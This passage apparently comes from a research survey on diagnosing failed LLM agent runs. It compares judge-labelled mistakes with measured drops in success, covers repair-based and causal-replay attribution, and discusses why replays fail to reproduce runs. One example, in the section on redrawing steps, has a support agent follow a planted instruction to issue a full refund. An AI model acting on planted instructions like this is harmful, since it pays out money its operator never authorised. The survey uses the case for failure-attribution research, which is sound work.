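Four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) labelled all 47 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software engineering background labelled 30 of them under conditions designed for human annotators. The table shows where their labels fell. The point of no return is the earliest step after which the researchers could be reasonably confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

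| Source of labels | Labels | Before the largest drop | At the largest drop | After it | After the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 162 | 67 | 7 | 45 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Human annotator | 23 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels matched the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell most. For 66% of the labels, that chance didn't fall at the labelled step. In another 26 cases, a judge said that a failed run contained no mistake. The human's labels were not clearly better, since Shen and colleagues measured the change at 10 of them and found no drop at 5.

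The exact-match result probably understates the judges' accuracy, because the measurement they were compared against often misses the step with the largest drop. When the researchers simulated their own method on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, moreover, no single step accounted for half the loss.

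The finding that 66% of labels show no drop is stronger, but noise affects it too. Many of the estimates used 16 continuations on each side of the label. If the true chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.4, samples of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. Noise would rarely hide a large drop, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

A more basic problem is that a step can be decisive in Who&When's sense without any drop in $V$. Once the Matplotlib agent has adopted the wrong idea, it will almost always write the wrong fix, so its chance of success is already close to zero and writing the fix doesn't lower it further. But the run might succeed if someone replaced that fix with the correct one. The judges may often be identifying mistakes that a correction could repair but that the agent would rarely have avoided by itself.

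### Restarting at the labelled step

Shen and colleagues also calculated whether the labels could help a system decide when to abandon a run and start again. They defined the restart point as the first step where starting over, limited to the number of steps left, would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting there raised the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge had labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

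Much of this difference comes from how the calculation treats runs that would have succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting those runs risks losing the success. The researchers assumed that the policy based on $V$ would never restart such a run. On failed runs alone, restarting at the step labeled by either model gave an expected success rate of 0.32, slightly better than the 0.29 for the measured restart point. Labels from GPT-5.5 and o3 gave only 0.16 and 0.12, because they often came so late that few steps remained.

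So the two newer judges' labels come early enough to be useful if one already knows the run will fail. Their main weakness here is that they also report mistakes in successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, flagging none of the 10 successful runs, as did the human annotator, who flagged one.

The researchers also ran real restarts for the 30 runs that had a restart point. The agent succeeded in 39% of 240 fresh attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. In 13 of these runs the restart point was step 0, so the restart was another attempt at the whole task.

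A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results for the labels. In 60 failed runs, 14 of the judges' 217 labels matched the largest drop, and 63% showed no drop. Restarting at the measured point gained only 0.05. This agent often ran out of steps, so some of its drops may reflect the shrinking step budget more than any mistake.

The first agent's 47 runs came from only 18 tasks, mainly because the researchers needed tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Both agents used the same software and models from the same family. A different agent could recover easily from a step that ruined a run for one of these two, so a drop in $V$ doesn't show that the action was bad in general.

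### Judging a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a model's diagnosis of an agent's failed run by trying the correction the model proposes. The agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The model reads the complete log of a failed run, chooses one step, and supplies one replacement action. The researchers restore the system to its state just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue.

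The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. To allow for this, the researchers also restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue from there. They call this control a paired placebo, and define

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the replacement} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

Each rate comes from five continuations. When the researchers repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although they had selected runs that usually failed again when restarted at the first irreversible action. DoVer's success rates include any recoveries of this kind, so they probably overstate how much its edits helped.

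Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Causal repair ranged from 32.3 percentage points to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, whose 95% interval was 40 to 63. No difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain. All the failures came from a single simulated environment, and one small model produced 41 of them.

These results support the objection to treating a drop in $V$ as the only sign of a decisive step, because an agent with almost no chance of recovering by itself can still succeed if one action is corrected. At the steps Grok 4.7 chose, the agent succeeded about 4.5% of the time after repeating its original action and 55.8% of the time with the replacement.

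One failed run shows how much the choice of action matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed the automatic check because its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes instead of none. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which led to no successes, compared with three when the original refund was repeated, so its causal repair was −60 points.

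A successful repair doesn't have to address the first cause. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips reading the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could repair the run, but so could making it issue the correct refund, even though that wouldn't address the reason for the mistake. Both repairs get full credit if the agent then succeeds.

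The score also depends on whether the model can do the task. A model that works out the correct refund can repair the run without knowing why the agent got it wrong. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene at the final step of every run, its causal repair score was still 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose the step. A model may also find the first mistake but get no credit because its replacement is poor or the agent repeats the mistake later. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some of them needed more than one correction.

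## Which effect a replayed run estimates

When an experimenter changes one step of an agent's run and lets it continue, the agent makes every later decision again, so the outcome may differ because of the change or because the agent happened to choose differently later. The experimenter can let the agent decide afresh, reuse the random numbers from the recorded run, or make the agent repeat its recorded actions. People could call any of the three results "the effect of the step", but the step may have an effect under one method and none under another.

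### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model. At step $k$ the agent is in a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, its tools and all the messages so far. The agent draws an action $a_k$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, which gives the probability of each possible action in that state, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$. When the run ends, a function chosen by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1.

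The method offers five interventions on a step:

- redraw the action from the same policy in the same state
- force a particular action
- replace the observation that came back
- edit the context, meaning the messages the agent sees
- change the policy from that step onwards, for example by switching to another language model

After any of these, the agent continues to the end. Its decisions are partly random, so the method runs the continuation many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

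Shah assigns blame by redrawing the agent's choice at a step. This doesn't require anyone to supply a correct action, and it leaves the agent unchanged, so the result shows how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to choose. *CausalFlow* instead forces corrections proposed by a language model and gives a step a score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success. A step can score 1 in *CausalFlow* and almost zero under redrawing if the agent would rarely choose the correction by itself.

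When the agent redraws a step, it also redraws every later step. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem to have a large effect, because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the decision that mattered. To correct for this, Shah blames the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, since redrawing after that point no longer rescues the run.

Suppose a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. If the lookup is resampled and the run continues from there, the agent decides again and might well not issue the refund. Resampling the tool call probably changes nothing, because the agent has already decided. The decision is the latest step at which resampling affects the refund, and Shah's method identifies that step in a demonstration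 based on this case.

### Steps that fail only together

Redrawing one step at a time can't divide responsibility between two mistakes that were both needed for a failure. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the rest. A step's Shapley value is the increase in $v$ from adding it to the steps before it in an order, averaged over all possible orders of the steps.

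Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to divide among the steps is $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, where $q$ is the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong, which implies $q = 0.3$. So $v$ is 0.09 with neither mistake held in place, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. Holding a mistake in place adds 0.21 to $v$ if the other isn't already held and 0.70 if it is, an average of 0.455. The method's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the remaining step.

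Redrawing the steps separately gives 0.70 for the later mistake and 0.91 for the earlier one, because when the earlier step is redrawn, the agent redraws the later one too. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total. The latest-step rule would assign all the blame to the later mistake. The equal split, which gives each mistake a credit of about 0.45, describes the situation better. But it does not predict the effect of a repair, since correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure every time.

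The calculation also takes a lot of compute. A run of 50 steps has about $10^{15}$ possible sets, so the method samples a limited number of orders, which widens the intervals.

### A chain of four steps

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a very small model to show how much depends on the treatment of later steps. It has four actions, each either 0 or 1. The first three, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are fair coin flips. $a_1$ is a retrieval, and $a_3$ is a tool call that usually acts on what the retrieval found:

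$$a_3 = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } u_3 < q \\ 1 - a_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_3$$

Here $u_3$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $q$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.5. The actions $a_0$ and $a_2$ affect nothing. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $u_3$ was 0.77, so the outcome $y$ was 1.

In the table, each effect is the average outcome after redrawing a step, minus the recorded outcome.

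| Step | Fresh randomness | Reused randomness | Later steps pinned | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$, inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| $a_2$, inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, the agent draws new random values for every step after the redrawn one. If we redraw $a_0$, the retrieval becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so does the tool call. The average outcome is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the effect is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Redrawing the retrieval leads to the same calculation. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold could separate the inert step from the decisive one.

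Redrawing a step and everything after it is the same as restarting the agent just before that step, so the effect depends only on what happened earlier. The action we wanted to assess matters only through the recorded outcome.

We can isolate each step's contribution by comparing restarts from just before and just after it, as Shen and colleagues did. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, write this contribution as $v_t - v_{t-1}$, where $v_t$ is the expected outcome after step $t$. In Mahale's chain, the expected outcome starts at 0.5, rises to 0.95 after the retrieval and reaches 1 after the tool call. The steps therefore contribute 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05, with the zeros belonging to the two inert steps. The contributions sum to the actual outcome minus the outcome expected at the start.

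### Reusing the recorded randomness

Mahale's own remedy is to redraw one step and reuse the recorded random numbers for all the later ones:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{reused}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a_k'),\ U_{>k} = u_{>k}\,\big] - y$$

where $a_k'$ is the redrawn action and $u_{>k}$ are the random numbers recorded after step $k$. If we redraw $a_0$, the retrieval's coin lands as it did before, the tool call follows it, and $y$ is still 1. The effect is exactly zero. If we redraw the retrieval, $u_3$ is still 0.77, so the tool call copies the new value and $y = a_1'$. The average is 0.5 and the effect is −0.5.

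An inert step always scores zero by this method, but a step that scores zero may still matter. Suppose $u_3$ had been 0.95. The tool call would then do the opposite of whatever the retrieval says, and

$$y = 0.5\,a_1' + 0.5\,(1 - a_1') = 0.5$$

for either value of $a_1'$. The recorded outcome would also be 0.5, so the retrieval's effect is zero. It still influences the outcome directly, but its influence through the tool call cancels this. In 20,000 simulated runs, $u_3$ was 0.9 or higher 9.7% of the time, close to the expected one run in ten.

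Fresh randomness doesn't help here, because the retrieval's effect is then also $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The contributions defined by He and colleagues do show what happened. If the retrieval was 1 and the tool call 0, the retrieval contributes +0.45 and the tool call −0.45.

The cancellation is exact only when $w$ is 0.5. With $w = 0.6$, redrawing a retrieval of 1 in such a run would change the outcome by −0.1 on average, compared with −0.3 if the tool call stayed the same. So even if exact zeros are rare in practice, misleadingly small effects may not be.

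### Reusing randomness in a language model

A language model samples text one token at a time, and an edit to an earlier step changes the probabilities it samples from. One kind of sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the recorded run, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the edit. A random number of 0.3 picks B before the edit and A after it, even though B's probability is still 0.4.

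Reusing the random number keeps the same token 60% of the time in this example. Maximal coupling, the best possible method, would keep it 80% of the time, but it needs the full probabilities from both runs. In Mahale's tests on synthetic distributions that differed by a similar amount, maximal coupling produced matching tokens 82% of the time, whatever the vocabulary size. Reusing the random number produced matching tokens 63% of the time in one test with 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000, a realistic vocabulary size.

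*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses Gumbel-max sampling. The sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If we reuse these numbers, the chosen token can change only if another token has become more likely relative to it.

Using this sampler in Mahale's chain would remove the cancellation. Suppose that in the original run the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, which had a probability of only 0.1. If the redraw changes the retrieval to 0, a tool call of 0 has a probability of 0.9, so the sampler leaves the tool call at 0. The outcome falls from 0.5 to 0 on those redraws, and the retrieval's average effect is −0.25.

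Both versions of the tool call have the same probabilities, so no number of logged actions could distinguish them. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, describe this as a general problem and address it by assuming a particular relationship between the random noise and the actions. An engineer can usually look up which sampler the software uses instead of making an assumption. But a step's blame in a particular run would still depend on a detail of the sampler that doesn't affect how often the agent takes any action, which is uncomfortable.

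The choice may matter less over a long run. He and colleagues note that the altered run gradually loses its connection to the recorded one as the two diverge. The result is then closer to an average over fresh runs than to a counterfactual about the recorded run.

### Pinning the later steps

A step's direct effect is defined as it is inside a network, except that the experimenter pins the agent's later decisions instead of activations:

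$$\text{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a_k',\ a_{>k} := a_{>k}^{\text{recorded}})\,\big] - y$$

To find the direct effect of the retrieval in the original run, we hold the tool call at 1. The outcome is then $0.5\,a_1' + 0.5$, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Mahale subtracts this from the effect with reused randomness to get the mediated effect, the part that comes from changing later decisions. Here the mediated effect is $-0.5 - (-0.25) = -0.25$.

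Half of the redraws set the retrieval to 0, but the pin still forces the tool call to be 1. Without the pin, the agent would make that call after a retrieval of 0 only one time in ten. This is like a search returning a different hotel and the agent still booking the original one. A more reliable agent would do this even less often without the pin, only one time in a hundred if $q$ were 0.99.

Mahale first reported the plausibility of the pin as an average over all redraws, which is always one half:

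$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This average hides the problem because it includes redraws that left the retrieval unchanged and so tested nothing. Mahale now reports the two groups separately. In the simulation with $q = 0.9$, the agent would have taken the pinned action 89.9% of the time when the retrieval was unchanged and 9.7% when it had changed.

A similar mismatch can arise between an agent's history and its environment. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and an experimenter edits the log to remove the deletion. If the file is still missing, the agent faces a combination of history and environment that no real run would have produced. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that measuring the total effect of such an error requires either restarting the run before the error or repairing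 the environment along with the history.

Some experiments hold fixed only part of what follows an edit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced one of a model's replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's later messages as recorded, and let the model write its later replies again. They studied 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, replacing at least one reply improved the final score. For one of the five models, they also regenerated the later replies without any edit, and editing still showed a benefit over this control. Because the user's messages were fixed, the results leave out any effect the edit might have had by changing what the user wrote next.

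Dividing the mediated effect by the total effect gives the share that worked through later steps only if the direct and mediated effects have the same sign. Suppose a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also leads a later checking step to raise a flag. Mahale models this with $y = 0.2\,a_1 - 0.8\,a_3$. The retrieval's total effect is +0.3 and its direct effect is −0.1, so its mediated effect is +0.4, or 133% of the total. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before noticing the problem, which mediation researchers had described decades earlier.

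When several agents are involved, an investigator may also want to know how much each agent's later decisions contributed to an effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's advice at step 10. Their method attributes 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. It then uses Shapley values to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI. They suggest that the clinician might deserve only 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10, because a clinician could hardly be expected to predict how the AI would respond.

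### When the agent has only one choice

Redrawing a step cannot show how it affects the outcome if the agent always takes the same action there. If $q$ is 1 in the four-step chain, the tool call always copies the retrieval. Redrawing the tool call then gives 1 every time, so this has zero effect whether the later randomness is fresh, reused or made irrelevant by pinning. But the tool call still affects the outcome, since forcing it to be 0 would lower $y$ from 1 to 0.5.

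Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action. If it never did, a zero effect means that nobody tested an alternative.

Real agents probably often take the same kind of action each time they are restarted from the same point. He et al. restarted a coding agent four to six times at each of ten points, and at five of them it always began with the same kind of action on the same target. At such points, they force a different action and actually run it. The experimenter has to choose that action, and the result describes a decision that this agent might never make.

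### Where the outcome became fixed, and whose action changed it

Mahale also compared two rules for choosing a single step to blame in each of 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule, which selects the latest step, selected the tool call every time. The other rule, which selects the step with the largest effect under reused randomness, selected the retrieval in 52 runs and the tool call in eight. Eight in 60 matches the share of runs in which the retrieval's effect cancelled out, leaving the tool call with the largest effect.

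Both answers are reasonable. The outcome became fixed at the tool call, the last point at which deciding again could change it. The retrieval accounted for most of the effect on the outcome, because the tool call usually just followed from it. An engineer who wants to add a final check would look at the tool call, while one who wants better decisions would look at the retrieval.

Another weakness of the latest-step rule is that its result depends on the number of reruns. Redrawing the tool call produces a different call only one time in ten, so there is a 35% chance that ten reruns would show no change. The rule would then move on to an earlier step. The inert step just before the tool call has the same expected effect under fresh randomness, and if its reruns happened to include enough changes, the rule would wrongly identify that step as the cause.

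### What replays of real agents can detect

Shah and Mahale tested their estimators only on synthetic models, where they knew the right answer in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp count only two such models in the tests of Causal Agent Replay. Mahale designed an experiment to compare ordinary logging measures with causal effects in a working system, but had no access to a suitable system and published the plan without results.

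Two studies of live agents suggest that most single-step effects are hard to detect, even with a well-defined question and many reruns. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model doing household tasks in a text-based game. At each of 172 steps, Zhang forced the agent to take either the recorded action or one of four alternatives, then let it continue with fresh randomness. The effect was the success rate with the recorded action minus the average success rate with the alternatives. With 16 continuations for each action, the confidence interval for the effect excluded zero at only 3 of the 172 steps.

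Zhang then repeated the experiment with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.736, but their rank correlation was only 0.330. This would happen if a few steps had large effects both times and the rest were too close together to rank. The rank correlation within individual runs was higher, with a median of 0.600, but ties made it impossible to calculate for 14 of the 43 runs.

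He and colleagues had even less success with a coding agent that had to find the files that needed changing. They estimated 190 step effects, using eight continuations from each point. About 5% were significant at the 5% level, as expected if no step had any effect, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The outcome varied much more predictably from task to task than from step to step. Small effects may still exist, but when the outcome is success or failure, eight continuations can only measure success rates in increments of 12.5 percentage points, which is too coarse to detect small effects individually.

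## Whether the record reproduces the run

A replay's accuracy depends on the saved state it starts from, which can be incomplete without any sign of it. If it is incomplete, the replay may differ from the recorded run even without the change being tested, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute the difference to that change.

### Copies that agree with one another

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often this happens in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. A fixed script made the correct tool calls in place of a language model, and the environment made each call fail with a probability of 5% or 20%. The researchers saved a snapshot at 24 points, restored five copies of each, and let the script continue from each copy. The copies were identical to the snapshot byte for byte, so they had the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data.

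At all 24 points, the five copies behaved the same as one another. But they differed from the original run, which had continued without interruption, at 9 points when the failure rate was lower and at 20 when it was higher.

The environment decided which calls would fail by drawing from a single stream of random numbers. A seed fixes the whole stream, but the snapshot didn't record how many numbers the run had used. Suppose the stream begins 0.41, 0.73, 0.88, 0.03, and a call fails if its number is below 0.05. The original run has used three numbers by the time of the snapshot, so its next call draws 0.03 and fails. Each copy starts in a new process with the same seed, draws 0.41 and succeeds. Comparing the copies with each other can't reveal the error because they all restart from the beginning of the stream.

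Fixing the seed even made the fault harder to notice. An earlier version of the experiment used no seeds, and its copies disagreed with one another at 17 and 22 of the 24 points. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the stream, every copy matched the original run at both failure rates.

The final scores would not have revealed the problem either. They were the same in every condition because the script retried failed calls up to ten times, and every call eventually succeeded. A real agent might respond to a failed call by guessing or changing its plan, but the experiment didn't test whether such differences affect a model's behaviour.

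An incomplete snapshot can mislead someone testing a repair. Suppose the call that drew 0.03 led the agent to guess, and the guess was wrong. An experimenter restores the snapshot, edits an earlier message and lets the agent continue. The call now succeeds, and so does the agent, whether or not the edit helped. A control like the one in *ReplayRCA*, which restores the same state without the correction, would reveal the mistake because it would succeed too. But the tool would have worked in both runs, so they would not explain the recorded failure.

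### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's failure on its history should report a replay certificate, which gives the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run under a fixed test policy and compares it with a threshold set in advance. The reference must be separate from the restored runs. It can be the original run continuing, or a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps from the start. States rebuilt this way matched the original at all 24 points.

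How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the effect being estimated. An estimate that reuses the recorded random numbers concerns one particular run, so it needs an exact match. An average over fresh continuations needs only similar outcome rates from the restored and original states, but establishing that similarity takes repeated runs. None of the replay methods discussed, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, reports such a measurement.

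A certificate also covers only what the test policy uses. If the script never opens a file, a perfect match doesn't show whether that file was restored correctly.

With the state restored, the experimenter changes only the history that the agent sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of change:

- **Healed history** corrects the agent's errors in place or substitutes an ideal history.
- **A provenance swap** keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent.
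- **A placebo history** has the same length and number of turns as the original, with inert or idealised content.
- **Counterfactual injection** inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

An agent may do badly after a long, error-filled conversation because of the errors' content, the conversation's length, or the appearance that it made the errors itself. These possible causes usually occur together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier experiment in which models explicitly corrected the same wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from a user, a tool or memory than when it was presented as their own thought. Correcting the errors in a conversation wouldn't by itself distinguish the effect of their apparent source from the effect of their content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that compares the possible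 causes but haven't run it.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Even with the environment fully restored, the language model may compute slightly different numbers the second time. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240.

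Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that repeated runs differ mainly because the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, varies. The software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order in which numbers are added. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user's own log doesn't show. People often blame the graphics chip's many cores, which may finish in a different order each time. But a typical forward pass adds its numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results.

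At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. This removes deliberate randomness, but a rounding difference can still decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". If an agent's runs diverged this way, every later step would follow from a slightly different history.

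All 1,000 answers were identical once the software kept the order of addition the same for every batch size. In a separate speed test, a version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Answers may still differ on a different chip or software version.

Replay can also split the attention sums differently unless the software prevents it. The model originally wrote its answer one token at a time, while a server resuming the run may read the whole history at once. In tests with mixed batches, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) found that one prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while every prompt gave just one in a deterministic mode.

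Users of a company's hosted model usually can't switch on such a mode. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four comparisons matched, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. This is a very small test at temperature 1, and the host may have ignored the seed.

Outputs also depend on the hardware. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran the same models on NVIDIA and AMD chips. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fewer than one in ten output scores were exactly equal. Only about a third of OLMoE's long responses were the same on both, although its accuracy on standard tests was almost unchanged.

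### Different experts for the same token

Rounding differences can be especially disruptive in an MoE model because they can determine which of two nearly tied experts runs. In the earlier four-expert example, moving one score from 0.99 to 1.01 changed the layer's output from 1 to −0.63. In a dense model, such a small change would normally have a small effect.

Reinforcement learning provides a large test of how often recomputing a run changes its routing. One program, the inference engine, generates answers quickly. Another, the training engine, then recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the model. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Wenhan Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of routing decisions differed. Each token passes through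 48 routers, and for 94% of tokens the routing differed in at least one of them.

If an engineer has only the text of a failed run and recomputes the routing with another engine, the reconstructed record will probably contain mistakes for almost every token. Matching output probabilities do not rule this out. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two experts that compute the same thing for a token give the same probabilities, so nobody can tell from the probabilities which one ran.

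*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of disagreement with different software and a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE. Across 6,000 positions, the engines chose different experts in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Where they disagreed in seven or more layers, 18.5% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 between the engines, compared with 4.5% where they agreed in every layer.

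This is an association, and the causation could partly run the other way, since larger numerical differences are also more likely to change the routing. Even for tokens that the engines routed identically in every layer, their log-probabilities differed about three times as much as in a dense model. One possible reason is that the engines had routed earlier tokens differently, since only 0.25% of tokens followed text on which their routing agreed completely. Yu and colleagues note that separating these causes would require forcing both engines to use the same routes.

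### Replaying the recorded routes

Wenhan Ma and colleagues had already done something close to this. Their method, rollout routing replay, records which experts the inference engine selects and makes the training engine use them. The training engine still computes its own weights for those experts:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in R$$

where $R$ is the recorded set of experts and $s_i$ is the training engine's score for expert $i$. This reduced the estimated KL divergence between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 for a dense model. Because only the routing changed, the result is good evidence that different routes caused about half of the original divergence. Several training runs that had collapsed without replay remained stable with it.

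Later systems have adopted the method, with less complete results. *Relax* (2026) reports that it reduces the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%. Replaying recorded routes restores the choice of experts, but as *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains, the activations, the scores and the weights on the selected experts can still differ.

Replay can also be the wrong choice for training. Jin and colleagues object that it gives no learning signal to experts that the current router would select but the earlier one didn't. They instead discard the answers on which routing has changed most. Their objection doesn't apply to fault attribution, where the aim is to reproduce what the old router did. But if the model's weights have changed since the failure, recorded routes can't restore the old computation. *Miles v0.1* (2026) similarly warns that replay may help little when training uses answers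 from earlier versions of the model, because the mismatch has other causes.

Increasing numerical precision on only one chip can make a replay less faithful. When Fuadi and colleagues increased the precision of OLMoE's calculations on the AMD chip alone, agreement with the NVIDIA run on the first layer's experts fell from 99.5% to 92.9%. The more precise calculation no longer rounded its results as the NVIDIA run had. With higher precision on both chips, 98.4% of responses were identical.

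If someone intervenes by forcing a different expert in one engine and compares the result with probabilities logged by another, the difference includes the effects of every other routing decision that changed between the engines. A fairer baseline is a rerun without the intervention, in the same engine and with the same batch size.

### What logs leave out

Agent logs usually store text, but a model reads tokens, and the same text can correspond to several sequences of tokens. A model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", for example, while the software that converts text back into tokens produces a single token. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an agent to work in a computer terminal. They note that the software that formats the conversation may also drop the model's earlier reasoning or change the spacing in a tool call, so they save the original tokens. Saving the tokens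 and using routing replay together reduced the average difference in log-probability between their engines from 0.021 to 0.013. They attribute the remaining difference partly to numerical differences between the engines.

T1's routing record, like vLLM's, holds only the selected experts' IDs. The model has 48 MoE layers and runs 8 of 256 experts in each, so the IDs take 1,536 bytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a run of 33,000 tokens. Storing all 256 scores at two bytes each would take 16 times as much. Yu and colleagues identified near-ties with less data by recording only the gap in score between the last selected expert and the first one left out.

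Some of what a replay needs exists only in a running program's memory. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the saved database files of a second environment, AppWorld, the program kept using a copy it already had in memory, so the restore had no effect. No error message appeared, and they noticed only because they compared the database's contents after the restore with the saved contents.

They also criticise a check in an earlier AppWorld study that rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded code. The check compared hashes of the code rather than of the state it produced, so the hashes would still have matched if a tool had returned something different the second time.

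Software versions are easy to forget because their effects can be tiny. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran that study's published analysis with an unsupported version of Python, two of six tables failed an exact comparison because values differed by around $10^{-15}$. They first blamed random resampling and relaxed their test. With a supported version, all six tables matched exactly, so the relaxed test had been unnecessary.

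Missing records can also bias a collection of runs. If T1's routing record is missing, the system stops that round of data collection instead of dropping the affected run, because Yang and colleagues don't want to train only on runs where recording worked. Someone studying failures should be at least as careful, since a crash that breaks the agent may also stop the logger.

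## What a fault report can claim from traces alone

Sometimes an investigator has only a trace, perhaps because the model has since changed or a rerun would issue real refunds. Even without an intervention, the trace can support four kinds of claim, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Claim | Assumption | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| These components ran, in this order | The logger recorded every call during the run itself | A call bypassed the logging code, or two machines' clocks disagreed |
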